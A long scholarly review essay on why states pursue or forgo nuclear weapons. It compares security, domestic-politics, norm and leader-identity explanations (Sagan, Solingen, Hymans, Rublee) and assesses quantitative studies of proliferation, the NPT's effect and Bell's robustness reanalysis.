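Ukraine's disarmament went against what many American scholars expected in the early 1990s. Most of them accepted some version of neorealism, the theory that states have no authority above them and must therefore protect themselves. The security explanation of nuclear choices grew out of this theory. Bradley Thayer wrote in 1995 that security was "the only necessary and sufficient cause of nuclear proliferation" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, maintained that in half a century no country had stopped another that was determined to get the bomb.

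Neorealists expected nuclear weapons to spread in a chain, because each new arsenal would threaten a neighbour and force it to respond. They also expected the end of the Cold War to speed this up, as America's allies came to doubt its promises. John Mearsheimer's 1990 essay on the future of Europe was one of the best-known pessimistic forecasts. According to *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2006), the usual prediction at the time was that at least Germany and Japan would soon acquire nuclear weapons. Neither has done so. Some forecasters in the 1970s had also overestimated the spread, expecting as many as 35 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1980s. Hymans estimates in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* that only about a fifth of the states that could have built the bomb by 2006 had done so.

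A cautious neorealist can answer that states with a good protector do not need a bomb. Hymans thinks neorealists cannot consistently give this answer, because they spent the Cold War doubting that the United States would risk New York to save Berlin, and they believe that an ally may later become an enemy. Since a bomb takes years to build, a state that holds these beliefs should start at once. This conclusion goes too far, because a weak state that starts at once may lose its protector or suffer a preventive strike before it has a weapon. But few neorealists had worked out when such dangers would outweigh the benefits of a bomb, and their general forecasts were wrong by a wide margin.

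### Sagan's models and their conflicting advice

Sagan criticised neorealists' evidence as well as their forecasts. He argued that their histories relied on leaders' own accounts of their motives, and on finding a foreign threat that had grown or shrunk shortly before the decision. Etel Solingen later added that both methods favour the security explanation, since no leader admits to wanting a bomb to stay in office.

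Sagan proposed looking inside governments and comparing the security explanation with two others, domestic politics and norms. In his domestic-politics model, a weapons programme usually starts with scientists in a state laboratory, who like the project because it is exciting and brings them money. They find officers whose service would gain from it, and together they persuade politicians by exaggerating the threat and understating the cost. A foreign threat helps such a coalition make its case, but the coalition wanted the bomb anyway. India is his main example. Its scientists won over a politically weak Indira Gandhi and tested a device in 1974, ten years after China's first test, and nobody asked the armed services how they might use it. Sagan admitted that nobody had a good theory of when these coalitions form or win.

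For his norms model, Scott Sagan borrowed from sociologists who noticed that very poor countries run national airlines and science boards they hardly need, because their governments believe a modern state has such things. Some governments have thought the same about nuclear weapons. Sagan's example is France, where Charles de Gaulle seemed to care less about deterring a Soviet attack than about keeping France a great power.

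Sagan thought norms spread through power as well as persuasion. Religious opposition to slavery became an international norm only after the Union army had won at Gettysburg and British warships had patrolled the Atlantic. Likewise, powerful states created the non-proliferation norm because it suited them, and then found that it restricted them too. He conceded that the security model best explains the largest number of decisions to build the bomb, but argued that different cases have different causes. This is probably true, but it is hard to refute without a way to predict which cause will matter in which case, and Sagan left that to others.

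The security and norms models also lead to policies that the United States can't fully combine. If security matters most, it should keep promising to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, including by using them first, and its promise in the NPT to pursue disarmament is little more than a gesture to foreign opinion. If norms matter most, the United States teaches other governments that great powers threaten first use when it does so itself, and it makes the treaty look fraudulent when it neglects disarmament.

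The domestic-politics model conflicts less with the other two. Based on it, Sagan suggested, for example, that lenders such as the International Monetary Fund subtract the estimated cost of a suspicious nuclear programme from a country's loans, or that foreign governments help its weapons scientists find other work. He also suggested offering Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. India tested weapons in 1998, less than two years after the article appeared.

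### Prudence towards neighbours and allies

In *Power versus Prudence* (2000), T. V. Paul kept the idea that states want security but argued that nuclear weapons can reduce it. A weapon acquired for protection frightens neighbours, who may arm in turn, and may drive away an ally. A prudent government anticipates these reactions and often decides that it is safer without the bomb. Paul therefore expected nuclear weapons mainly in regions with severe and lasting conflicts, among states without a dependable protector.

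Some politicians did reason this way. Tage Erlander told his foreign minister in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Argentina's diplomats knew that a nuclear test by Argentina or Brazil would make the other feel bound to follow.

Debs and Monteiro object that the Soviet Union and Pakistan built the bomb although both could foresee an arms race. They add that American threats of abandonment worked on Taiwan but not on Israel, and that Iraq and Sweden never got nuclear weapons, although both had dangerous neighbours and no firm guarantee. Iraq is a poor counterexample, because it tried hard to get nuclear weapons until a war and UN inspectors stopped it. Sweden counts against Paul's prediction about regions but supports his account of how leaders think.

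A harder problem is that a prudent government might either forgo nuclear weapons or build them. It has good reason not to provoke a rival it expects to stay non-nuclear, but good reason to arm first if it expects the rival to arm anyway. Pakistan's leaders were not obviously less prudent than Argentina's, but their neighbour India had already tested a device.

### Coalitions that need open markets

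Solingen thinks leaders judge a nuclear programme mainly by how it affects their hold on power. A government whose supporters are exporters, banks and finance ministries needs foreign customers, loans and technology. A bomb would put these at risk by inviting sanctions and alarming investors. It would also increase spending on the state enterprises and armed forces that such a government wants to cut back. A government that relies on protected industries, the army and nationalist feeling has less foreign business to lose, and it can use the bomb to win support at home.

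Solingen first set out this argument in 1994, in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, an article about countries undecided between building nuclear weapons and renouncing them. Its official summary lists trade, aid, technology, investment and smaller budgets among the gains that turn liberalising governments against the bomb. Her book *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. Most East Asian leaders had staked their survival on export growth, while most Middle Eastern leaders had relied on self-sufficiency and nationalism. More governments in the Middle East kept seeking the bomb. North Korea, the main exception in East Asia, also had the most closed economy there.

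Solingen, in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book, argues that American protection does not by itself explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan decided against nuclear weapons. Protection by a great power did not stop Britain, France, Pakistan or North Korea from building them, and Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without it. Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its weakest and President Nixon and other American officials had hinted that they might tolerate a Japanese bomb. She also argues that leaders in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei chose the alliance partly because it let them concentrate on growth.

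These comparisons show that a protector is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Solingen's claim that economic strategy explains the choice of alliance is less convincing. South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile communist armies and would have wanted American help even with closed economies. Taiwan also resisted American demands more than Solingen suggests when she borrows another scholar's question of why it yielded "so readily". It argued, delayed and was working on nuclear weapons again in the 1980s, when its economy depended heavily on exports.

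Solingen allows two exceptions. An outward-looking government may still seek nuclear weapons if an inward-looking neighbour is seeking nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. It may also keep nuclear weapons acquired before the country's economy opened. Both exceptions are sensible, but the first makes the theory's prediction depend on foreign threats again. Debs and Monteiro point out that many governments with such neighbours have not sought nuclear weapons, and that the theory does not explain why.

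They also object that Solingen cannot explain why inward-looking governments in the Soviet Union, China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired the bomb while those in Egypt, Iraq and Libya did not. The objection is fair if her theory is meant to predict which states succeed, but it matters less if the theory is about which states try, because Iraq and Libya both tried for years.

Solingen accepts that the balance of power mattered more than domestic coalitions in some cases. Her main complaint is that studies omitting coalitions will credit alliances and threats with effects they did not have. But a study that looked only at the economic coalition would get the timing wrong in South Korea, where Park Chung-hee promoted exports while seeking a bomb, and in Argentina, which was proposing mutual inspections before it opened its economy.

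### Leaders who want the bomb

Hymans thinks leaders matter more than coalitions, though coalitions last longer. He also asks why any state has nuclear weapons, since most leaders have had no strong wish for something so dangerous and unpredictable. Scholars had usually asked why so few states have them, as if nearly everyone wanted them.

In *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of his book, Hymans argues that leaders can't decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons by adding up costs and benefits, because nobody can work out the consequences in advance. Leaders rely instead on a settled idea of what their nation stands for and how high it ranks compared with a particular foreigner or group of foreigners. Hymans calls this idea a national identity conception, and it has two dimensions.

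The dimension of solidarity concerns whether the leader thinks the two sides have anything important in common. An "oppositional" leader sees them as natural enemies. A "sportsmanlike" one may compete fiercely but believes that both belong to some larger community, as Olympic rivals do. The dimension of status concerns whether the leader thinks the nation is at least the other's equal (a "nationalist") or beneath it (a "subaltern"). The combinations produce different emotions:

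| | Nationalist: "we are their equals or better" | Subaltern: "we are beneath them" |
|---|---|---|
| **Oppositional: "they are our natural enemies"** | Fear and pride; wants the bomb | Fear without pride; more likely to seek a protector |
| **Sportsmanlike: "we and they belong together"** | Pride without fear; wants nuclear technology and independence but no bomb | Neither; little interest in the bomb |

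Hymans says that only oppositional nationalists, who feel both fear and pride, want the bomb badly enough to take the risk. In his account, they regard the bomb as an absolute necessity, rather than drifting into the decision or treating it as a last resort.

Hymans tested this on France, Australia, Argentina and India. Argentina's military rulers, who thought a bomb would be a "strategic absurdity", are his example of pride without much fear. In India, the outlook of the first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, prevailed among leaders into the 1990s, and the country declared itself a nuclear power only in 1998, under a Hindu nationalist government. His theory fits 1998 better than 1974, when a leader from Nehru's party and family exploded a nuclear device. He treats the 1974 test as something short of a decision to arm.

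Hymans coded how leaders described the outside world in their major speeches, so that he would not have to infer a leader's identity from his nuclear policy. For Australia he used thirty years of foreign policy speeches and scored each prime minister on solidarity and status. Two scored as oppositional nationalists towards the communist countries, John Gorton (1968–71) and his successor, William McMahon. Of the two, only Gorton tried to get the bomb, and McMahon tried to stop him. Hymans admits that the speeches are only one indicator and not always the best. Because the theory fits only one of these two men, the speeches alone cannot give it much support.

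Debs and Monteiro ask where these identities come from. A leader with a dangerous neighbour is more likely to see that neighbour as a natural enemy, so the identity may just be an effect of the threat. The Australian case partly answers this objection, because Gorton and the prime ministers around him faced much the same situation in Asia and reached different conclusions about the bomb. Sweden, covered earlier, is harder to reconcile with Hymans's theory, in which leaders arrive in office with a stable identity and act on it. Erlander turned against nuclear weapons gradually, while he was in office. F. W. de Klerk is also hard to fit, since he helped to oversee the building of South Africa's bombs as a minister and ordered their destruction soon after becoming president.

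### Persuasion, conformity and identification

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) uses social psychology to explain how a norm could change what a government does, a question Sagan had left open. She distinguishes three ways. In persuasion, leaders' preferences change and they no longer want the bomb. In social conformity, they may still want it, but they follow the norm to gain approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, they follow the example of another state or group that matters to them, from habit or because they want to be like it.

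All three lead to the same public behaviour, so Rublee had to look for differences in how governments debated the bomb. She studied Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Japan and Egypt are useful to compare because each had a rival with nuclear weapons, but Japan had much stronger public feeling about the bomb and much stronger American protection.

Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Johnson in January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test, that he personally thought Japan should have the bomb if China did. In December 1967 he announced the three non-nuclear principles. Sato had apparently not been persuaded, but much of the Japanese public had opposed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he needed its consent to govern. Scholars whom his government secretly consulted in the late 1960s warned that a Japanese bomb would alarm other countries and isolate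 Japan, which is an argument for conformity. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, because conservatives in the governing party resisted giving up the option. On Rublee's definitions, persuasion explains much of the public's attitude and conformity explains at least some of the leaders'.

Besides the norm against nuclear weapons, Japan had American protection and an export economy. Solingen says that so many causes favored restraint that it was almost inevitable. If so, Japan's case cannot show how much the norm added.

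Egypt is harder for the sceptic to explain, because it had a motive to build nuclear weapons and no ally that had promised to use them in its defence. It had fought several wars with Israel, which had nuclear weapons by the late 1960s. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but for years refused to ratify it unless Israel also joined. It ratified the treaty in 1981, although Israel still had not joined.

Egypt's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks more like conformity or identification than persuasion. President Anwar Sadat had turned from Moscow to Washington and wanted Egypt to be one of the respectable states that the Americans supported. He had also made peace with Israel, was receiving large amounts of American aid and hoped to buy Western reactors, which was much easier for a treaty member. He might have ratified the treaty in the same year even if he had cared nothing for norms.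 Egypt's case shows that a state can forgo the bomb while its rival has one, but it does not show how much Sadat was influenced by the wish for approval and how much by aid.

### Telling a norm from a fear of sanctions

The clearest evidence that norms restrain states would come from a state that wanted the bomb, could have built it without much punishment, and still held back. If a state never wanted the bomb, a norm had nothing to restrain. Hymans thinks the non-proliferation regime looks so successful partly because few leaders wanted what it forbids. If a state would have been punished, it may have held back only out of fear. A government that holds back out of fear should resume work when the threat of punishment weakens, as South Korea did with its missiles under President Carter. One that is conforming to other states' behavior should reconsider if respected states start to arm. A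 government persuaded by the norm should continue to hold back in either case.

Japan in the early 1970s comes closer than most cases to this test. If Nixon was ready to tolerate a Japanese bomb, Japan had less to fear from the United States, the most important source of possible punishment, yet it still did not build one. But despite the American hints, Japanese leaders may still have feared the reaction of China, the Soviet Union or their own voters.

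Private papers can also help show whether a government was moved by fear of sanctions, desire for approval, or persuasion. Officials who fear sanctions write about loans, fuel and troops, while those who want approval write about which countries their own will be grouped with. A persuaded government may hardly mention nuclear weapons, or may rule them out as unacceptable before discussing the consequences. The Ukrainian disarmament committee, whose members could not accept threatening a city, is a rare private example of something like persuasion. Most records are probably as mixed as the South African foreign ministry's 1988 memorandum, which gave both moral and practical reasons.

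Even good evidence may not settle the matter, because sanctions can depend on norms. If Sagan is right that the NPT helped Western governments to threaten Ukraine together, the norm influenced those governments, while Ukraine may have responded only to the threat. A historian could find no trace of the norm in Kyiv and wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Debs and Monteiro challenge the norm-based explanation most directly. Six states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel) acquired nuclear weapons before the NPT came into force in 1970, so the treaty's norm cannot explain why they did and others did not. Four more (South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired them afterwards, so the norm did not stop them. Debs and Monteiro add that the superpowers designed the treaty largely to keep West Germany non-nuclear. They think much of what Rublee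 calls persuasion could just as well be coercion by the nuclear powers.

Constructivists, scholars who stress shared beliefs, have a reasonable reply about the six states that built the bomb by 1970. If the bomb brought prestige in the 1950s and suspicion only later, as Sagan argues, more states should have built it in the earlier period. Six did so in the 25 years to 1970, about one every four years, and four have done so in the 56 years since, one every fourteen, although many more countries can now build a bomb. But great-power pressure, export controls and inspections also grew after 1970 and would produce the same slowdown.

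A norm can be real even if some states break it, so the four later cases are less damaging than they look. But a government that wants the bomb can stay out of the treaty or leave it, as these four did, so the good record of the remaining members does not show that membership restrained them. Hymans also objects that if the norm were decisive, the states that defied it should be outcasts, yet India and Pakistan were widely recognised states with elected governments when they tested weapons in 1998.

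He also notes that far more states could build the bomb than had it even before the regime became effective in the mid-1970s. Two years before the NPT opened for signature, Sweden's government refused the money that would have kept its weapons option open. This timing is strong evidence against the idea that the NPT caused most restraint. It is weaker evidence against the influence of older moral objections to nuclear weapons, which Inga Thorsson and the Swedish churches were already voicing in the 1950s.

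Sagan's comparison with slavery is a good answer on the treaty's origins, because powerful states can impose a norm for selfish reasons and still become subject to it. His best example concerns the United States, which nobody could easily punish. American negotiators had insisted that a treaty banning nuclear tests must let any member leave after ten years, and Pentagon officials considered this necessary for security. The Clinton administration dropped the demand in January 1995. Senior officials had come to believe that non-nuclear states thought it illegitimate, given the NPT's promise of disarmament. They also feared that it would endanger that spring's conference on extending the NPT. So the norm mattered to them largely because other governments held it and could vote on the extension, which fits conformity better than persuasion.

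The charge that persuasion is really coercion is harder to answer in particular cases. It applies most to conformity, because disapproval and material punishment usually come together. A government that fears losing both its reputation and its reactor fuel may not know which fear decided the matter. The evidence of persuasion is stronger for publics, parties and negotiators than for the leaders who made the decisions. Norms probably made restraint easier to defend and harder to reverse in Japan, Sweden and Ukraine, but none of these cases shows that a norm alone stopped a government that badly wanted the bomb and had a safe way to get it.

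### Whether security lies underneath

In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago (2025) accepts that domestic politics and norms affect nuclear decisions but argues that security concerns determine how they do so. He re-examines Sagan's cases and adds Iran and North Korea.

Iran is his best evidence. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini, who thought nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, froze the Shah's reactor contracts and cut the atomic energy organisation. Another senior cleric, Mohammad Beheshti, told his aides that Iran needed the bomb, but he did not prevail. Iran then fought a long war with Iraq, which used chemical weapons while most of the world did little about it. In 1984 Iran asked its German contractor to finish the reactors at Bushehr. A. Q. Khan, who later supplied Libya, visited in 1986 and 1987, and sold Iran centrifuge designs and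 400 centrifuges. In October 1988 the speaker of parliament, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, told the Revolutionary Guard that in a serious war "all the moral teachings of the world are not very effective".

The 1984 request was for power reactors and is weak evidence of interest in weapons, but the purchases from Khan are much harder to explain as civilian. If Farago is right about them, being attacked led the most powerful man in the country to set aside a moral objection within a few years. This gives serious reason to doubt that norms hold in wartime, but it does not show that security explains restraint in countries that were not under attack.

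Farago is less persuasive about reversals. He says defeat in the Falklands helped bring down Argentina's junta, and that civilian rule then eased the country's foreign tensions, which allowed it to give up its nuclear ambitions. By this account, a change in domestic politics improved Argentina's security. On Ukraine, he thinks the Budapest assurances made a deterrent unnecessary, although Ukrainian leaders privately expected little from them.

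He suggests that de Klerk's wish to keep South Africa's bombs from the ANC or white extremists was itself a security motive. He also counts North Korea's need to avoid economic collapse as a matter of security, which lets him explain why Kim Jong-il agreed in 1994 to freeze the nuclear programme despite his generals' objections and the official doctrine of self-reliance. Solingen could just as easily claim that decision for her own theory, since Kim was exchanging a nuclear programme for fuel, trade and his regime's survival. If security includes a ruler's survival at home as well as the country's safety from attack, it can explain almost any decision to build the bomb or give it up.

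## Statistical tests of the explanations, since 2004

Scholars who must define and measure security before they look at the outcome cannot stretch the word to fit it. Since 2004, political scientists have coded threats, alliances, trade and other possible causes for most of the world's countries and compared them with what each country did about nuclear weapons. The comparison includes the many states that never considered a bomb, which historians of nuclear weapons seldom study. If foreign threats explain Pakistan's bomb, they also have to be weaker, on average, in the countries that did nothing to get one.

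### How the models work

The data form a long table with one row, or country-year, for each country in each year. Sweden in 1958 is one row and Sweden in 1959 is another. One column records whether the country was pursuing nuclear weapons that year (1) or not (0), and the other columns hold the possible causes. A common model, the logit, estimates how far each cause shifts the odds of pursuit, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

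logarithm of the odds = constant + b₁ × first cause + b₂ × second cause + …

A positive coefficient b means that pursuit is more likely where that cause is stronger and the other variables are the same. A hazard model instead estimates the chance that a country will take a step in a given year if it has not yet done so.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, used a hazard model and a multinomial logit model to distinguish between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They found that proliferation was associated with economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a great-power guarantee and little integration in the world economy. The findings on threats and guarantees support the security explanation, and the finding on economic integration supports Solingen's argument about open economies.

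The measures behind these findings are crude. *Utility of Social Modeling for Proliferation Assessment* (Coles, Brothers and colleagues, 2009) describes them. A country is treated as having enough industry for a bomb if it makes its own steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Threat is measured by the country's average number of military disputes a year over five years and by whether it has a lasting rivalry. A security guarantee means a formal defence pact with a great power. By that rule Sweden had no protector in the 1960s, although its officers were counting on the United States.

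Coles and colleagues at an American government laboratory also used Singh and Way's data to rank the variables by how much each one reduces uncertainty about whether a country has acquired the bomb. Industrial capacity came first, followed by military disputes and income per head. Neither alliances nor trade openness was among the seven most useful variables. They called the model preliminary, and the ranking may show little more than that poor countries without steelworks cannot build nuclear weapons, which does not explain why countries that could build them choose not to.

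In a 2007 study, Jo and Gartzke separated a country's opportunity to build nuclear weapons from its willingness, and tested a longer list of causes, including diplomatic isolation, domestic unrest and international norms. They found that security concerns and technical capacity help to explain which countries start a programme, while security, economic capacity and domestic politics help to explain which acquire weapons. NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had slowed the spread of weapons worldwide.

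Singh and Way also tested whether a country's level of democracy mattered. Way and Weeks (2012) note in *Making it Personal* that many earlier studies had found that regime type made little or no difference to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. They concluded that scholars had been comparing the wrong regimes, and that dictatorships in which one person holds most of the power are more likely than other governments to seek nuclear weapons.

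### Leaders who had been rebels

In *When Leaders Matter* (2013; final version 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz use a dataset with one row for each leader in each year. They argue that former rebels should want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do, because they value national independence unusually highly, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. They define a rebel as anyone who took part in an effort to overthrow a government before coming to office. The definition covers Mao Zedong, Charles de Gaulle and the mostly non-violent Jawaharlal Nehru.

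Their sample has 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 41 leaders in 16 countries pursued nuclear weapons, in 214 of 6,735 leader-years, or about 3 per cent. The table gives the main estimates from their fullest model. The last column converts each coefficient (b in the formula) into a multiplier of the odds.

| Possible cause | Coefficient | Odds of pursuit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
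| Leader is a former rebel | 2.09 | 8.1 |
| Alliance with a nuclear-armed superpower | −1.53 | 0.22 |
| NPT membership | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Each additional neighbouring country | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| Each civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Each point towards democracy on a 21-point scale | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Income per head (logarithm) | 0.09 | 1.10, but may be chance |
| Each percentage point of trade relative to GDP | −0.02 | 0.98, but may be chance |

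Fuhrmann and Horowitz illustrate the size of the first effect by comparing two leaders in otherwise typical circumstances. The one without rebel experience has about a 4 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, or odds of about 0.04. The odds for the one with rebel experience are 8.1 times as high, at about 0.34, or a 25 per cent chance. Both figures are high because the calculation leaves out the years a leader has already spent in office without seeking a bomb, and each such year makes a later start less likely.

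Countries led by former rebels may want nuclear weapons whoever leads them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore controlled for recent civil wars, for leaders who took power in coups and for the type of regime. They also compared leaders within the same country, which left only 621 observations because this method excludes countries that never pursued the bomb. In each test, former rebels were still more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons.

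The link between rebel experience and pursuing nuclear weapons is less secure than a sample of 1,322 leaders would suggest. Fuhrmann and Horowitz code 29 of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb as former rebels, but 14 of those 29 governed France or Yugoslavia, where a whole political generation had fought in the wartime resistance. Six of the Yugoslavs held the rotating presidency one after another in the 1980s, so they hardly made six separate decisions. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that dropping the French leaders changes the results little.

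Some of the model's predictions are also hard to believe. It gives West Germany under Helmut Schmidt in 1974 a 28 per cent chance of having a bomb programme, and 76 per cent if he had been a former rebel. West Germany had already signed the NPT, and it ratified the treaty in 1975. Willy Brandt, the chancellor who signed it, had worked underground against the Nazi government, so he was arguably a former rebel.

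Most former rebels did not seek the bomb either. In the 1980s, when the gap was wide, former rebels pursued nuclear weapons in 8.4 per cent of their years in office, and other leaders did so in 2.2 per cent of theirs. Alliances with nuclear powers appear to deter leaders who were never rebels, but not former rebels. This result, which appears in a footnote, may be the most useful one for the study of restraint. It fits the case of Park Chung-hee, who came to power in a coup and started Project 890 while American troops were stationed in South Korea.

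### Coding disputes and the ten bombs

A model's results are only as reliable as its dates for nuclear programmes, and those dates are often doubtful. Jo and Gartzke date the start of a secret programme to the year when a suspect state's nuclear activities "are seen to increase noticeably", which makes well-hidden programmes look shorter than they were. They also record no programme for Australia, because they count its work on the British bomb project as part of Britain's programme, and none for Egypt, because it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed to produce plutonium.

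Fuhrmann and Horowitz used Bleek's data, which did not count Argentina, Egypt, Syria or Taiwan among the states that pursued nuclear weapons. Leaving out Taiwan is hard to defend, since the United States had to shut down Taiwan's weapons work in 1988. They chose these data partly because former rebels had led almost all of the excluded cases, so including them would only strengthen the result, and they confirmed that it did. But adding Taiwan, an NPT member from 1970, would weaken the case that membership restrains states.

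Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that scholars seldom checked whether their findings held up under other reasonable codings of the data. They also said that the models left out prestige and bureaucratic power, both central to Sagan's own theories, and often used poor proxies for the factors they did include.

These choices matter a great deal because only ten states have built the bomb, the last of them North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. There were very roughly 8,000 country-years between 1945 and 2006, so a country acquired the bomb in about one of every 800. Removing one case lowers this rate by a tenth. The uncertainty from chance is larger, since a count of ten is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from about five to eighteen.

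Comparisons between groups of countries are much more fragile, because one uncertain date can change the result. Only four of the ten acquisitions came after the NPT entered into force in 1970. From then until 2006, the treaty's non-nuclear members account for about 5,000 country-years and countries outside it for about 1,000. If North Korea got the bomb in 2006, after it had left the treaty, members made none of the four acquisitions and outsiders made all of them. Membership then perfectly predicts not acquiring the bomb, so an ordinary logit cannot produce a finite estimate of its effect. But American intelligence agencies judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea, then still a member, had probably already made one or two bombs. If they were right, members made one acquisition and outsiders three, and outsiders were about 15 times as likely as members to acquire the bomb in a given year.

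### Modelling reversal

Most of these studies examine a country's progress towards nuclear weapons and pay little attention to any later reversal. Fuhrmann and Horowitz drop a state from their main sample once it has nuclear weapons, so that sample excludes F. W. de Klerk's decision to dismantle South Africa's weapons.

Mattiacci and Jones built a multistate model that treats having no programme, pursuing a bomb and possessing one as separate conditions. It estimates the chance that a country will move from one condition to another, in either direction, and so allows the same cause to have different effects on starting and stopping.

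One study found that latency, meaning possession of the skills and plants needed to make nuclear weapons, makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire them, but also more likely to reverse course. It suggests that a latent state gives up less by stopping because it could restart more easily. Several of the cases seem to fit. Brazil became more willing to accept limits after its navy had learned to enrich uranium, and South Korea's weapons engineers kept working on missiles and explosives after Park suspended their project. Sweden fits less well, because it gave up the option when preserving it had become expensive, and its researchers later closed their plutonium laboratory.

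Their second finding is that the non-proliferation regime (the treaty together with its inspections and export controls) discourages states from starting a weapons programme, but that states that already have one are less likely to give it up under the regime. One possible reason is that governments with secret programmes fear exposure, as South Africa's did when it planned never to admit building its bombs. Another is that the regime has already discouraged the less committed governments, so those still pursuing a bomb are the most determined. In that case, the regime would not be causing them to continue.

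In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) examines which foreign policies bring about nuclear reversal. Using data for 1945 to 2012, Petrovics finds that lasting commitments to cooperate work best, while sanctions and threats carry the greatest risk of speeding a programme up. But governments usually threaten the hardest cases, which would make threats look worse than they are.

### Whether the NPT makes a difference

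A similar problem affects every attempt to measure what the NPT has achieved. Members pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but a state that does not want the bomb loses nothing by joining and gains access to civilian technology. The states that joined may therefore be the ones that would have forgone nuclear weapons anyway.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that of 13 quantitative studies, six found that proliferation was lower among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It also explains that the treaty's effect is hard to identify because the data record all members alike, and governments that wanted a bomb had no reason to say so. Some governments joined without ever wanting a bomb. Others wanted one, joined reluctantly under pressure and were then hindered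 by inspections. In a few countries, leaders who wanted a bomb inherited a treaty that their predecessors had ratified.

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that did not. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on its known characteristics, and compared members with non-members in country-years that were otherwise closely alike, including in that likelihood. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members 1.14 per cent.

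A treaty with no effect could produce the same gap. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 14 want the bomb, and each of the 14 pursues it in one year out of five whether or not it has joined the treaty. Only four of the 14 join, compared with 66 of the other 86. The 70 members then pursue the bomb in 1.14 per cent of their country-years (4 × 0.2 ÷ 70) and the 30 non-members in 6.67 per cent (10 × 0.2 ÷ 30).

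Fuhrmann and Lupu's method would remove much of this gap if the 14 countries differed visibly from the rest, for example by having more rivals, but none of it if they differed only in their leaders' private wishes. CSIS regards the study as the most credible statistical answer so far and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to overturn the finding. But wanting a bomb could be a factor that large. CSIS therefore also suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, one that the available data could not settle even if they were accurate and plentiful, because no one can assign countries to the treaty at random.

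Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar concluded in 2007 that threatened countries tend to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and countries that need energy tend to join. According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, this does not match the history of several advanced nuclear states, and their model leaves out the difference between signing and ratifying. Japan and Egypt, for example, both signed years before they ratified.

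The case histories suggest that the treaty has some effect, but a smaller one than the fivefold or sixfold difference in the estimates. Fuhrmann and Horowitz list ten countries as pursuing nuclear weapons at some time between 1970 and 2000, and six of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Yugoslavia) were NPT members for at least part of that time. Of those six, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb, compared with three of the other four. Inspections and the threat of punishment may well have hindered members more than signing the treaty did.

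### Mark Bell's reanalysis

By the mid-2010s scholars had proposed far more causes of proliferation than there were states that had built nuclear weapons. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested how well 31 variables from the quantitative studies held up. Solingen and Malnight describe his methods and findings, then reply to them, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023).

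Bell's first technique was extreme-bounds analysis, which estimates a variable's effect in a very large number of models, each with a different set of other variables, and records how the estimate changes. A robust effect should keep the same sign and roughly the same strength in nearly all those models. A scholar who always uses three controls could test each of the 31 variables in 4,060 different ways and publish only the most impressive result. Such checks matter because results can differ between models. Income per head, for example, was one of Singh and Way's main findings but made no clear difference in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model.

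Cross-validation tests a model by fitting it to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. A model with many variables can fit past cases closely by picking up chance patterns, and then predict new ones badly. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that, given one leader who pursued the bomb and one who did not, their model assigns the first a higher probability of pursuit 97 per cent of the time. That is impressive, but they calculated it for the same leaders they used to build the model. The share of correct predictions would be an even worse guide, because always predicting "no pursuit" would also be right in about 97 per cent of their leader-years.

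The third technique, random forests, does not assume that the effects of different causes add up. The computer grows hundreds of decision trees, each from a random sample of the data. One tree might first divide countries by whether they have a lasting rival, then divide those with a rival by income, and so on until each group is mostly pursuers or mostly non-pursuers. Each division must use a variable from a small random subset, so that the trees differ. The forest's prediction is the trees' combined vote. This method can show, for example, that a rival matters only for countries above a certain income, which an ordinary logit would miss unless the researcher thought to test for it.

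Bell found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Most were not robust, and together they predicted little better than a very simple model. He also criticised the literature for giving little idea of which causes matter most, not being open about these limits, and assuming that a cause has the same effect in every region and decade. Kaplow and Gartzke also thought scholars had concentrated on explaining proliferation at the expense of predicting it, and in *Predicting Proliferation* (2016) they used statistical learning to build a model to forecast it.

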